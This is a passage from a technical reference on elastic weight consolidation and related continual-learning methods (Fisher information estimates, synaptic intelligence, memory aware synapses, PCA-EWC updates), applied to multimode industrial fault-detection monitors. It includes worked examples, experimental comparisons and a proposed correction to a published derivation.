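| Uniform penalty of 5.05 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.55 | 2.79 |

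The uniform penalty is too weak on the first parameter and too strong on the second. It lets the first parameter drift to 1.33, which adds 0.55 to the old-mode loss. EWC penalizes changes to that parameter more heavily and limits the increase to 0.17. The uniform penalty also holds the second parameter near its old value, which barely helps the old mode but adds 1.39 to the new-mode loss. EWC lets the second parameter move, which adds 0.16 to the old-mode loss and cuts the parameter's contribution to the new-mode loss to 0.02.

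No uniform penalty matches EWC on both losses. A uniform penalty of 6.8 matches EWC's old loss of 0.33 but gives a new loss of 3.04, compared with 1.67 for EWC. A uniform penalty of 1.8 matches EWC's new loss but gives an old loss of 2.53, more than seven times as high as with EWC.

In this example the penalty is identical to L₁, so EWC at λ = 1 finds the same parameters as training on both modes together. No other values of the two parameters would lower both losses. In a real monitor, the penalty only approximates L₁, so EWC only approximates the result of joint training.

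In the table, λ = 0 removes the penalty, so EWC becomes plain retraining. As λ grows, the first parameter freezes early, the second freezes at about a hundred times that λ, and eventually the model stays as it was and learns nothing about the new mode. A very large λ can also make training diverge. The total curvature for a parameter is 1 + λFᵢ, and gradient steps overshoot further each time if the step size exceeds 2 divided by that curvature. At λ = 100, the step-size limit for the first parameter is about 0.002. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, reports that the loss sometimes diverged when λ was too high.

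### What the derivation assumes

The derivation sets the gradient to zero, which requires the old model to be at an optimum of the old loss. If training on mode 1 had stopped early, at (0.8, 1) instead of (1, 1), raising the first parameter to 0.9 would lower the old loss from 0.20 to 0.05, but the penalty for the move would still be 0.05. EWC keeps parameters close to the old model's values even when those values are wrong, so engineers should train the model to convergence on mode 1 before they compute the importances.

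The penalty can be justified without assuming that the old parameters minimize the old loss. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) starts from the requirement that the loss on each old sample stay the same. To first order, moving the parameters by Δ changes the loss on sample i by gᵢᵀΔ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that loss. Squaring these changes and averaging them over the samples gives ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the empirical Fisher, the common substitute for the Fisher information that uses gradients on the observed data. Because the changes are squared, EWC resists parameter changes that lower the loss on old samples as well as changes that raise it.

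EWC also assumes that the new solution lies close to the old one, because the quadratic formula is accurate only near θ*. The error grows with the cube of the distance, according to *FGCARL* (2026), which applies the same expansion to medical images. In the two-sensor example, turning the kept direction by an angle φ raises the average SPE in mode 1 by 9 sin²φ, and the quadratic approximation is 9φ². At 16°, the angle between the two modes, the approximation is only 3% too high. At a right angle it is about two and a half times the true value, so EWC would resist large turns more than it should. For other losses the approximation can be too low, which leaves the old mode with too little protection.

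*Few-Shot Self Reminder to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) reports that EWC kept reasonably good accuracy on digit images that differed between tasks by a linear change, but its accuracy fell sharply when the change was nonlinear and the tasks were less alike. A method that matched the old model's outputs did much better.

The penalty assumes that a good solution for the new task exists near the old one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider this probable because neural networks are so large that many settings of the weights perform equally well. Aich (2021), in the tutorial *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, states that the regions of good solutions for all tasks must overlap.

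A small monitor may have no such overlap. The two-sensor monitor keeps one direction, and no single direction suits both modes. With λ = 1, EWC would put it about 8° from the best direction for each mode, and more than half of the healthy samples in both modes would raise an alarm if the original limits stayed in place. The penalty can find a shared solution only if the model has enough parameters for one to exist.

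Keeping only the diagonal of F treats each parameter's importance as independent of the others, but parameters often interact. For example, in a linear autoencoder with one encoder weight and one decoder weight, doubling the first and halving the second leaves every reconstruction unchanged, yet the diagonal penalty still penalizes both changes.

A variation on the two-parameter example shows how much this can matter. Let the old loss keep its curvatures of 10 and 0.1, but along the diagonals of the plane: 10 when both parameters rise together, and 0.1 when one rises as the other falls. The matrix is then

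H = [5.05 4.95; 4.95 5.05]

The matrix's diagonal entries are both 5.05, so EWC penalizes changes to both parameters equally. If the new optimum is at (3, −1), the full matrix with λ = 1 lets the model move almost all the way there along the flat direction, with a new loss of 0.03 and an old loss of 0.33. The diagonal penalty stops the model at (1.33, 0.67), with a new loss of 2.79. If the new optimum is at (3, 3), the model has to move in the steep direction, and the diagonal penalty lets it move too far. The old loss reaches 1.09, about three times as high as with the full matrix.

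Moser and colleagues proved that the largest curvature of a matrix over d parameters lies between one and d times the average diagonal entry. In the example it is 1.98 times the average, close to the maximum of 2. They note that trained networks usually have a few steep directions and many flat ones, which pushes the ratio towards the upper end. Two layers with the same average importance can therefore forget very different amounts.

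Some later methods keep more of the matrix. *Continual Learning With Quasi-Newton Methods* (2025), for example, adds a second term to EWC's penalty that covers some of the interactions.

### The 2017 experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on random patterns, images of digits and video games. In the random-pattern test, the simplest of the three, a linear network with 1,000 weights learned to associate random binary patterns with binary outcomes, one after another, and the researchers measured how well it could still recall the first. With plain gradient descent, recall faded slowly until the number of patterns approached 1,000, and then exponentially. With EWC, recall declined slowly throughout, and the network retained more patterns near its capacity. Beyond capacity, EWC did worse than plain gradient descent because it could only make weights harder to change. At worst, a saturated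 network cannot recall old patterns or learn new ones.

The second set of tasks came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task the researchers applied one random rearrangement of the pixels to every image, so all tasks were equally hard but each needed a different solution. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned three such tasks in turn, with 20 passes over the data for each. Under plain training, accuracy on the first task dropped as soon as the second began. With a uniform penalty the network forgot much less but could not learn the second task properly. With EWC it learned the new tasks and remained accurate on the earlier ones.

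In a longer sequence, the researchers compared EWC with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout had been the best earlier remedy, with reasonable results for up to two rearrangements. To give dropout a fair chance, they stopped training early when further training began to hurt the earlier tasks, and tried 50 combinations of settings. Dropout's average accuracy still fell as tasks accumulated, whereas EWC's error rate grew only modestly.

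"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compares the Fisher information of two image tasks to test whether they rely on the same weights. When the tasks differed only in a shuffled square of 8 × 8 pixels, they shared weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, the early layers used largely separate weights, while layers near the output still shared theirs. Operating modes probably resemble the first case more, since each sensor keeps its place and meaning and only the correlations change. If so, the old and new modes need the same weights, and EWC cannot rely on unused ones to learn the new mode.

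In a harder test, a deep Q-network, which learns to play from the screen image and the score, trained on ten Atari games in random order, returning to each game several times. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. According to the preprint by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), the games came from a pool of 19 that the network could master individually, and the researchers averaged the results over ten sets of ten games with four runs each. They multiplied the Fisher information by 400 and applied the penalty only to games that the network had played for at least 20 million frames.

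Without the EWC penalty, the total score stayed below one, so the agent could never play more than about one game well at a time. With the penalty, it learned and retained several games, although its total score stayed below the combined score of ten separately trained networks.

The agent in this experiment relied on three mechanisms besides EWC. It kept a store of recent experience for each game, used a separate module to recognize which game it was playing, and had a bias and gain for each game in every layer to shift and scale the signals. A monitor shifts and scales its inputs in much the same way if it normalizes each sensor with a separate mean and standard deviation for each mode.

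In a last test of the importance estimates, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that was smaller on weights with high Fisher values lowered the score less than uniform noise did, so the diagonal does identify important weights. However, noise confined to directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information should have done no harm, and it lowered the score as much as the noise scaled by Fisher values. The method underestimated how much some weights mattered, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered probably its chief limitation.

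Loke and colleagues replicated the main result on digits but found a smaller benefit. EWC protected the first task best, sometimes slightly reducing performance on later ones. Across ten tasks with rearranged pixels, EWC was clearly better than plain training only in accuracy on the first task. On digits rotated in steps of 10°, where plain training caused more forgetting, EWC also improved average accuracy. Their accuracy did not fully match the original, which they attribute to possible differences in tuning, network design or computing power.

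### How researchers regard EWC now

Van de Ven (2025) writes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that EWC is still one of the most popular continual-learning methods and that a large share of studies use it as a baseline. In that study, a network learned five tasks, each with two classes of photographs. Its final average accuracy was 69.5% without protection against forgetting and 83.3% to 84.9% with EWC, depending on how van de Ven computed the Fisher information.

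Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, call EWC foundational and widely used but consistently suboptimal. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, cites a 2018 study in which EWC failed when a network had to learn new classes step by step. That weakness matters less for a fault monitor, which does not choose among classes.

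The penalty can protect old knowledge poorly because of how it estimates each parameter's importance. In a classifier, the Fisher information squares a gradient that is proportional to the gap between 1 and the predicted probability of the correct class. A sample that the old model classifies with 50% confidence therefore counts 2,500 times as much as one it classifies with 99% confidence, because the gaps are 0.5 and 0.01. A well-trained model is confident about most of its old data, so most of that data barely contributes to the protection.

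Wiest found the same effect for any differentiable loss, including a monitor's reconstruction error. Healthy samples that the model reconstructs almost perfectly therefore have almost no influence on which parameters EWC protects. Removing this weighting raised accuracy on the ImageNet-R image set by 2.00 percentage points over standard EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

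## Estimating which parameters the old mode needs

EWC protects each parameter in proportion to its importance Fᵢ, so a poor estimate of Fᵢ leaves parameters the old mode needs free to change and restricts ones it doesn't need. Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave few details of how they computed Fᵢ and released no official code. According to van de Ven, researchers now compute it in at least five ways, all called EWC, and rarely state which one they used.

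### The two averages

Take a model that assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible output y for an input x. Its Fisher information for parameter i is

Fᵢ = E_x [ E_y [ (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)² ] ]

where E is an average and the derivative is the one at the old parameters θ*. The outer average runs over the old mode's inputs, so engineers have to compute it before they delete the old data. The inner average runs over outputs drawn from the model's own distribution, whatever output actually occurred.

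A classifier with two classes shows why the inner average matters. Suppose the model gives a sample a 90% probability of class A and 10% of class B, and a parameter adds directly to the logit, the raw score that the model converts into the probability of A. The derivative of the log probability with respect to that parameter is 0.1 for output A and −0.9 for output B, so the inner average is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Using only the observed class, A, gives 0.1² = 0.01, one ninth of the correct value.

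In a monitor, the inner average runs over every reading that Gaussian noise around the reconstruction x̂ could produce.

### Five versions in use

The exact version computes a gradient for every class on every old sample, squares it and weights it by the class's probability. A faster version does the same on a random subset, such as 500 samples. A third version draws one class at random from the model's probabilities for each sample. In the example, this third version returns 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 otherwise, which averages to the exact value of 0.09.

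The empirical Fisher uses only each sample's actual class. Its supporters argue that a well-trained model's probabilities approach the real class frequencies, so the empirical Fisher should nearly match the true Fisher. Optimization researchers have warned against substituting it for the true Fisher.

The crudest version squares the average gradient of a batch of samples. If two samples have gradients of +1 and −1 for some parameter, the average of the squares is 1 but the square of the average is 0, so the parameter looks unimportant. PyTorch, the standard neural-network software, returns only the combined gradient of a batch, which is probably why people do this. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use this version, and van de Ven thinks it is probably the most common one in the literature.

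Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fishers for Free?* that squaring a batch's gradient is valid only when the outputs are drawn from the model. Each sample's gradient then averages to zero, so the cross terms between samples cancel and the rescaled batch estimate is correct on average. With observed outputs, the cross terms don't cancel and the estimate is biased.

Van de Ven compared all five versions on two sets of images, each split into five tasks of two classes. The networks had a separate output layer for each task and trained for 2,000 steps per task, with 30 runs per version. Each version used the λ that worked best for it, chosen from a wide range. The times below are for the whole training sequence.

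| Version | Split MNIST, accuracy | Split CIFAR-10, accuracy | Split CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.1% | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 samples | 98.9% | 84.6% | 668 |
| Sampled output | 99.1% | 83.8% | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.1% | 83.3% | 817 |
| Squared batches of 128 | 99.1% | 83.4% | 667 |
| No EWC | 85.4% | 69.5% | 627 |

On the digit data, every version of the importance estimate reaches about 99% accuracy, but the batched version needs a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. This is partly because averaging 128 unrelated gradients before squaring makes the result roughly 128 times smaller. A λ from one paper therefore doesn't carry over to another unless both use the same importance calculation.

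On the photographs, the exact version scores 1.5 points higher than the batched one, but the standard errors are about 0.65 points each, so the lead is only suggestive. Van de Ven advises computing the exact version and using fewer samples if time is short. EWC added 41 seconds to training with 500 samples, compared with 345 seconds with the full data. Common practice differs. For example, *Affect and Effect* (2026), which classifies emotions from brain recordings, uses 500 random samples but computes the empirical Fisher instead of the exact one.

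Li and colleagues avoid the calculation. The training algorithm Adam already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for each parameter, and they use that average as the importance. On 100 image classes split into ten tasks, EWC reached 75.3% accuracy with Adam's average and 76.0% with the ordinary empirical Fisher, which took about 20 minutes to compute. Without rescaling λ, accuracy fell to 61.5%. At the second update, Adam's average also includes the gradients of the EWC penalty, so engineers would need to keep a separate average for the ordinary loss.

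### Samples that the model fits well

The algebra behind EWC's neglect of well-learned samples is short for a softmax classifier, which turns logits z into probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The gradient of its loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If h is the input to a weight in the last layer, that weight's importance is

Fₖ = E[(pₖ − yₖ)² h²]

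As the model becomes confident, p approaches 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so every term approaches 0. The exact version replaces (pₖ − yₖ)² with pₖ(1 − pₖ), which also shrinks, but more slowly. A sample classified with 50% confidence then counts about 25 times as much as one classified with 99% confidence, rather than 2,500 times as much.

Liu and Chang fix this by reversing the sign of every logit when computing the importance. The new probabilities are p̃ₖ = exp(−zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ), and (yₖ − p̃ₖ)² replaces (pₖ − yₖ)². When the model confidently predicts the correct class, p̃ for that class is close to 0, so its factor is close to 1. They call the method EWC Done Right, or EWC-DR.

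Liu and Chang ran their tests in the hardest setting for EWC, in which new classes keep arriving and the network must choose among all of them. On a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network learned 50 classes and then ten more groups of five. Final accuracy was 58.9% with reversed logits and 5.8% with ordinary EWC. The gap may partly reflect a weak baseline, since they built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that square batch gradients.

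Liu and Chang explain the gain by arguing that reversal gives the wrong classes negligible importance, but that holds only if those classes have similar logits. For example, if three classes have logits of 5, 0 and −5 and the first is correct, the reversed factors are 1.00, 0.00004 and 0.99. The least likely class then gets almost as much protection as the correct one.

Wiest found that reversal raised a segmentation score from 0.09 to 0.31 but did worse than ordinary EWC on ImageNet-R, scoring 56.9% compared with 59.8%.

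Reversing logits makes no sense for a monitor, which has none. Wiest's own repair works for any differentiable loss. Let r be the gradient of a sample's loss with respect to the model's output, and gᵢ the gradient with respect to parameter i. The importance becomes

Fᵢ = E[ gᵢ² / (‖r‖² + τ) ]

Dividing by ‖r‖² removes the effect of how well the model fits the sample. The small constant τ, set to 1% of the median ‖r‖², prevents division by zero. This version penalizes how far each old sample's output moves from the set of outputs that have the old loss, whereas EWC penalizes the change in the loss itself.

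Normalization raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 64.2% to 66.2%, but it made almost no difference on a sequence of language tasks, where the two methods scored 56.9% and 57.0%. It also limits the influence of bad data. When Wiest flipped 5% of the training labels in a small classifier, the mislabelled samples supplied 78% of the total importance in ordinary EWC and 5% after normalization.

### Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses

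Two other measures do without the Fisher information. Synaptic intelligence (SI), which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, introduced, credits each parameter with its share of the fall in the loss during training. At every step it multiplies the parameter's gradient by the parameter's change, and adds up the results:

ωᵢ = −Σₜ gᵢ(t) Δθᵢ(t)

Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (dᵢ² + ξ)

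Here dᵢ is the total distance that the parameter moved, and ξ is a small constant. The division turns the parameter's share of the fall in the loss into a measure of curvature. If a parameter with curvature 10 travels a distance of 1 to its optimum, the loss falls by 5 and Ω is 5. The SI penalty Ω(θ − θ*)² has no factor of ½, so it matches the true rise in the loss.

Synaptic intelligence (SI) needs no extra pass over the data, but it has to record its importance estimates Ωᵢ during training, so engineers can't add it to a finished monitor. Ωᵢ matches the curvature exactly only in special cases, such as when parameters don't interact. In general, it depends on where training started.

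SI's other weakness is noise. Zenke and colleagues noted that batch gradients inflate the estimate, and Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, showed by how much. SI uses the same batch for the gradient and for the step, so the noise in the gradient is multiplied by the same noise in the step, and the product does not average out. In Benzing's test on digits, this bias was five to six times as large as the quantity SI is meant to measure.

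Oddly, SI works well because of its bias. On a sequence of six photograph tasks, ordinary SI reached 74.4% accuracy, SI without the bias 72.5%, and the bias alone 75.1%. Benzing's explanation is that the accumulated noise approximates the square root of the Fisher information. Large batches have less noise, and accuracy fell to 70.0% with batches of 2,048.

*Self-learning sparse PCA for multimode process monitoring* uses synaptic intelligence (SI) on the grounds that gradients are readily available and the Fisher information is intractable. But the Fisher information of a squared-error model is easy to compute. The training algorithm uses all the data at every step, so it avoids the bias from minibatches, and SI measures each parameter's contribution to reducing the loss, as Zenke and colleagues intended.

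Memory aware synapses (MAS), a 2018 method, ignores the loss and asks how strongly the size of the model's output f(x) reacts to each parameter:

Ωᵢ = E_x | ∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ |

Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) needs no labels, and its importance estimates do not vanish when the model's predictions are confident. In Benzing's classifiers, these estimates closely tracked the square root of the Fisher information, and MAS performed about as well as EWC, at 73.7% against 73.1%. Other comparisons disagree sharply. MAS scored 13.7% against EWC's 5.8% in Liu and Chang's ImageNet test, but 46.0% against EWC's 64.2% in Wiest's.

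Liu and Chang identify a weakness in MAS they call redundant protection. MAS commonly works on raw logits, where a large negative value counts as much as a large positive one, so it also protects weights for classes the model has already ruled out.

### Which measure suits a monitor

A monitor learns from normal data that it reproduces closely, so small gradients are the usual case. Write e = x̂ − x for the residual of a sample and vᵢ = ∂x̂/∂θᵢ for the response of the reconstructed readings to parameter i. The loss on one sample is ‖e‖²/(2σ²), and its gradient is e·vᵢ/σ². The empirical Fisher is therefore

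Fᵢ = E[(e·vᵢ)²] / σ⁴

The true Fisher replaces the actual residual with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every sensor. Then (e·vᵢ)² averages to σ²‖vᵢ‖², and

Fᵢ = E[‖vᵢ‖²] / σ²

If every residual becomes ten times smaller while σ stays fixed, the empirical Fisher becomes a hundred times smaller and the true Fisher does not change. The true Fisher also approximates the curvature of the old loss better, because it omits only the part of the curvature that is proportional to the residuals.

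A larger λ can compensate when all residuals shrink together, but not when they are uneven. Suppose 99 samples have a residual of 0.1, one has a residual of 3, and the model's output is equally sensitive to a given parameter on all 100. The sample with the large residual then supplies 90% of that parameter's empirical importance but only 1% of its true importance. Plant data often contain a few such samples, caused by a sticking sensor or an unnoticed fault.

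The two-sensor monitor shows a second problem. Suppose it has two parameters: the angle of the kept direction, and a gain that multiplies the reconstruction and equals 1 after training. An autoencoder has such a gain because its encoder and decoder have separate weights. With σ = 1, the old loss has a curvature of 9 for both parameters, the variance of healthy readings along the line. The measures compare as follows, with Wiest's version taken without τ:

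| Measure | Angle | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the old loss | 9 | 9 |
| True Fisher | 9 | 9 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.09 | 0 |
| Wiest's normalized version | 9 | 0 |
| MAS | 0.38 | 18 |

The empirical Fisher gives the gain no protection. An autoencoder's target is its own input, so in this example the residual is always at right angles to the kept direction, while a change of gain moves the reconstruction along it. Normalizing the gradients does not help, because it changes the length of the residual and not its direction. MAS has the opposite problem. It gives the angle of the kept direction almost no weight, because a slight turn hardly changes the length of the reconstruction, yet a turn of a few degrees is enough to cause many false alarms.

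Engineers should therefore use the true Fisher. For each old sample, they run one backward pass per sensor to get the derivatives of that sensor's reconstruction, square them, and sum them over the sensors, then average over the samples. With 52 sensors and 500 samples, this takes 26,000 backward passes, which need little compute for a small autoencoder. For a plant with thousands of sensors, one pass per sample is enough if the input remains the original reading and the target, held fixed during the pass, is x̂ plus random noise of variance σ².

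Normalizing the Fisher may help less in practice than the algebra suggests. Wiest's test on forecasting weather, electricity use and traffic also used squared error, and the empirical Fisher did as well as the normalized version once λ was tuned. The mean squared error was 0.239 with the empirical Fisher, 0.242 with the normalized version and 0.273 without protection. However, a forecaster's target is not its own input, so the missing gain does not arise there.

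### What the diagonal leaves out

All of these measures keep only a diagonal. (Van de Ven's article states that EWC zeroes the diagonal elements, a slip for the off-diagonal ones.) The loss is severe when sensors are strongly correlated. Suppose a model predicts one reading as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ from two scaled sensors with a correlation of 0.99. With σ = 1, its Fisher matrix is the correlation matrix of the two sensors:

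F = [1 0.99; 0.99 1]

The full matrix has eigenvalues of 1.99, for raising both weights together, and 0.01, for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. Keeping only the diagonal gives a value of 1 in both directions, which is about half the correct value in the steep direction and a hundred times too large in the flat one. No λ corrects both errors, because it scales both directions equally. Doubling λ fixes the steep direction but makes the flat one two hundred times too large.

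The diagonal is an even worse approximation in measurements on real networks. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, computed the full matrix for a small image generator trained with squared error to remove noise from images. The diagonal's error was about as large as the matrix itself at every noise level. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) measured the overlap between the diagonal and the full matrix on a scale where 1 means identical up to a constant factor, and found about 0.09. Weighting all parameters equally scored 0.01. The diagonal still reduced forgetting in that experiment, so a poor approximation of the matrix can give a useful penalty.

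Wang and colleagues replace the diagonal with a single direction, the average gradient μ, and penalize only movement along it. This gave clearly better images than the diagonal when combined with replay of generated pictures, but both versions forgot heavily without replay. The method doesn't carry over to a fully trained monitor because the average gradient is zero at the minimum.

Kronecker factoring is more promising for autoencoders. It separately approximates each layer's block of the Fisher matrix as a product of two small matrices, A ⊗ B. In *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026), A holds the average pairwise products of the layer's inputs, and B holds those of the gradients on its output side. For a first layer with 52 inputs and 128 outputs, the full block has 44 million entries, the two factors together have about 19,000, and the diagonal has 6,656.

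One refinement, the eigenvalue-corrected version, rotates the parameters into the eigenvectors of A and B and keeps a diagonal there, which captures most of the curvature according to *ONG* (2025). *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) also lists low-rank approximations and Shampoo, a related factored method, but uses the plain diagonal to save computation. Benzing mentions a method that rotates the network to make the latest Fisher matrix diagonal, and another that keeps the full matrix of second derivatives for small networks.

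The Kronecker version is particularly attractive for a monitor because the first layer's inputs are the scaled sensor readings, so A for that layer is their correlation matrix. The diagonal approximation discards this information about the old mode.

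## Updating a PCA monitor with EWC, step by step

Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed EWC for neural networks, which learn by gradient descent, so adding the penalty to the loss requires no other change. PCA instead computes its loading matrix directly from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and these no longer solve the problem once the penalty is added to the reconstruction error. Zhang and colleagues developed a solver for the penalized problem and called the method PCA-EWC. Their overall approach is sound, but one step of the published derivation holds only in a special case and needs correcting.

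### The procedure

P₁ stands for the loading matrix from mode 1, and P for the matrix that the update looks for.

1. Collect normal data from mode 1, scale them, and fit ordinary PCA, keeping 95% of the variance. This gives P₁.
2. Set the control limits for T² and SPE.
3. Compute an importance matrix, which records how much mode 1 depends on each part of P₁. Store it with P₁ and delete the mode-1 data, apart from the small test set needed to check for forgetting.
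4. When the plant enters mode 2, collect normal data there and scale them with mode 2's own means and standard deviations. For the outlet-temperature faults, Zhang and colleagues used 1,080 samples, or 18 hours, half as many as from mode 1.
5. Starting from P₁, search for the P that minimizes the reconstruction loss on mode 2 plus the EWC penalty, under the condition PᵀP = I.
6. Compute V (the covariance matrix inside T²) and both control limits again, using the mode-2 data and the new P.
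7. When mode 1 returns, take a few healthy samples to get its current means and standard deviations, and monitor it with the updated P.

Only steps 3 and 5 differ from plain retraining. Step 4 requires the plant to be healthy, because the update learns any fault already present as normal behaviour. Step 5 keeps the number of directions l the same in both modes, and Zhang and colleagues leave lifting this restriction to future work. Step 7 applies mode 2's V and limits to mode 1, which can cause false alarms even when P suits both modes.

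### Minimizing the loss and the penalty together

Step 5 minimizes

J(P) = tr(X₂ᵀX₂) − tr(PᵀX₂ᵀX₂P) + tr[(P − P₁)ᵀ Ω (P − P₁)]

where X₂ holds the scaled mode-2 samples. The first two terms add up to the total SPE of those samples. The third is the EWC penalty, in which Ω is an m × m matrix with one row and one column per sensor. Zhang and colleagues set Ω = ½(λF + λ₀I), where F is the Fisher information from mode 1 and λ₀ is the strength of the prior, the term that EWC usually ignores. The loss here is a sum over samples and not an average, so a longer record from mode 2 weakens the penalty unless the engineer raises λ in proportion.

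Multiplying out the penalty and leaving aside constants turns J into a difference G − H of two functions:

G(P) = tr(PᵀΩP) − 2 tr(PᵀΩP₁)

H(P) = tr(PᵀX₂ᵀX₂P)

Both functions are convex (bowl-shaped), but their difference is not, so plain gradient descent can get stuck. Difference-of-convex programming is a standard way to handle such problems. As *A DCA-Like Algorithm and its Accelerated Version with Application in Data Visualization* (2018) describes it, each round replaces the concave part −H with a linear approximation at the current solution, then solves the resulting easier problem to get the starting point for the next round.

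This lowers J because H is convex, so it never falls below its tangent at the current solution Pₖ. Subtracting the tangent instead of H therefore gives a simplified objective that is never smaller than J and equals J at Pₖ. Any P that lowers the simplified objective from its value at Pₖ must lower J by at least as much.

The tangent of H at Pₖ is 2 tr(PᵀX₂ᵀX₂Pₖ) plus a constant. Zhang and colleagues combine it with the linear part of G into a single matrix:

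Rₖ = X₂ᵀX₂Pₖ + ΩP₁

The next P is the matrix with orthonormal columns that maximizes tr(PᵀRₖ). A singular value decomposition finds it directly. It factors Rₖ into U S Qᵀ, where U and Q have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal with non-negative entries, and the answer is

Pₖ₊₁ = U Qᵀ

Nie, Zhang and Li (2017) prove in *A generalized power iteration method for solving quadratic problem on the Stiefel* that P = UQᵀ maximizes tr(PᵀRₖ). The trace equals the sum of the singular values in S, each multiplied by the matching diagonal entry of QᵀPᵀU. None of these entries can exceed 1, and all of them equal 1 when P = UQᵀ. The rounds continue until the squared change in P falls below a small threshold.

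The added computation is minor. Zhang and colleagues count it in flams, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, and find that PCA-EWC adds at most

(4m²l + 1.5l²m + 4.5l³ + ml)t + 2m²l

flams to ordinary PCA, where t is the number of rounds. With nine sensors, three directions and 20 rounds, that is about 25,000. Forming X₂ᵀX₂ from 1,080 samples, which a plain refit also requires, takes about 175,000. Even with 1,000 sensors and 50 directions, one round needs only about 200 million.

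### A check on the published update

The check below is this reference's own algebra, not a published result. After the tangent replaces H, the problem for the next P is to minimize

tr(PᵀΩP) − 2 tr(PᵀRₖ)

but the update only maximizes tr(PᵀRₖ). The term tr(PᵀΩP) has dropped out. It disappears where the derivation writes Ω as LᵀL and then treats two problems as equivalent: minimizing ‖Z − LP‖² and minimizing ‖P − LᵀZ‖². When multiplied out, the former contains tr(PᵀΩP), while the latter contains tr(PᵀP), which always equals l.

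Dropping tr(PᵀΩP) is harmless if it is constant, but when PCA keeps fewer directions than there are sensors, it is constant only if Ω is a multiple of the identity matrix. The penalty then weights all entries of P equally, so the update is exact only when it lacks the parameter-specific weighting that defines EWC. *Monitoring nonstationary processes based on recursive cointegration analysis and elastic weight consolidation* (Zhang, Zhou and Chen, 2021) uses the same step to update a PCA model that also adapts to each new sample.

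The damage depends on Ω. The original PCA-EWC paper takes Ω from the second derivative of the likelihood but doesn't write out the result. *Continual learning-based probabilistic slow feature analysis for monitoring multimode nonstationary processes* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an explicit formula for a related model. The formula multiplies each sample's residual e by its transpose and by the squared length of the sample's coordinates, scales the result by the noise variances, and averages over the samples.

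For PCA with equal noise in all sensors, that formula removes the Fisher information from the update. PCA residuals are perpendicular to every kept direction, so eᵀP₁ = 0 and therefore FP₁ = 0. Rₖ keeps only the prior's contribution, ½λ₀P₁. With no prior, the two-sensor monitor moves in one round from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), practically the plain PCA solution for mode 2. J ends up no lower than it started, although a direction halfway between the two would lower it. In the published tests PCA-EWC retained its first mode, so either the prior was strong or the researchers computed Ω in some other way.

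Engineers who want to keep a sensor-by-sensor Ω can use the method of Nie and colleagues, which solves this kind of problem with the missing term included. Applied to J, it gives

Rₖ = X₂ᵀX₂Pₖ + ΩP₁ + (αI − Ω)Pₖ

where α is any number larger than the largest eigenvalue of Ω. The rest of the update stays the same. A needlessly large α slows convergence, since Nie and colleagues found the speed to be inversely proportional to it.

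### An importance matrix for directions

A better solution is to derive the importance matrix from the PCA likelihood. For a sample x and its l coordinates y, both written as columns, the negative log likelihood is ‖x − Py‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Each row of P affects only one sensor's reconstruction, so entries in different rows have a mixed second derivative of zero. Within a row, the second derivative for directions j and k is yⱼyₖ/σ², which is the same for every sensor.

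The importance therefore varies by direction, not by sensor. Averaged over mode 1, the products yⱼyₖ form the covariance matrix of the coordinates, Λ. PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, so Λ is diagonal and its entries are the l largest eigenvalues of mode 1's covariance matrix. The penalty becomes

λ tr[(P − P₁) Λ (P − P₁)ᵀ]

The quadratic term in this penalty is tr(PΛPᵀ), which equals tr(ΛPᵀP). Since PᵀP = I, that is just tr(Λ), a constant. Dropping it changes nothing, so the singular value step is exact with

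Rₖ = C₂Pₖ + λP₁Λ

where C₂ is the covariance matrix of mode 2. The noise variance σ² cancels, because it divides both the loss and the penalty. Using X₂ᵀX₂ instead of C₂ gives the same update if the engineer multiplies λ by the same factor.

This version is also simpler to store. With nine sensors and three directions, Λ has three numbers, whereas a sensor-by-sensor Ω has 45 distinct ones. The diagonal is exact here, at least after the first mode. The penalty restricts a direction more strongly the more mode 1 varies along it, so a direction that carries little more than noise can move almost freely.

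The derivation treats the coordinates y as fixed while P changes, although a monitor recomputes them as xP. For rotations that move a direction out of the original subspace, this overstates the rise in the old loss only by the small noise variance. Rotating the kept directions among themselves leaves SPE unchanged but still increases the penalty. This does no harm, because the solver can choose the rotation with the smallest penalty. However, the columns of the new P are then not the eigenvectors of C₂, so V is no longer diagonal and T² must be computed with the full matrix.

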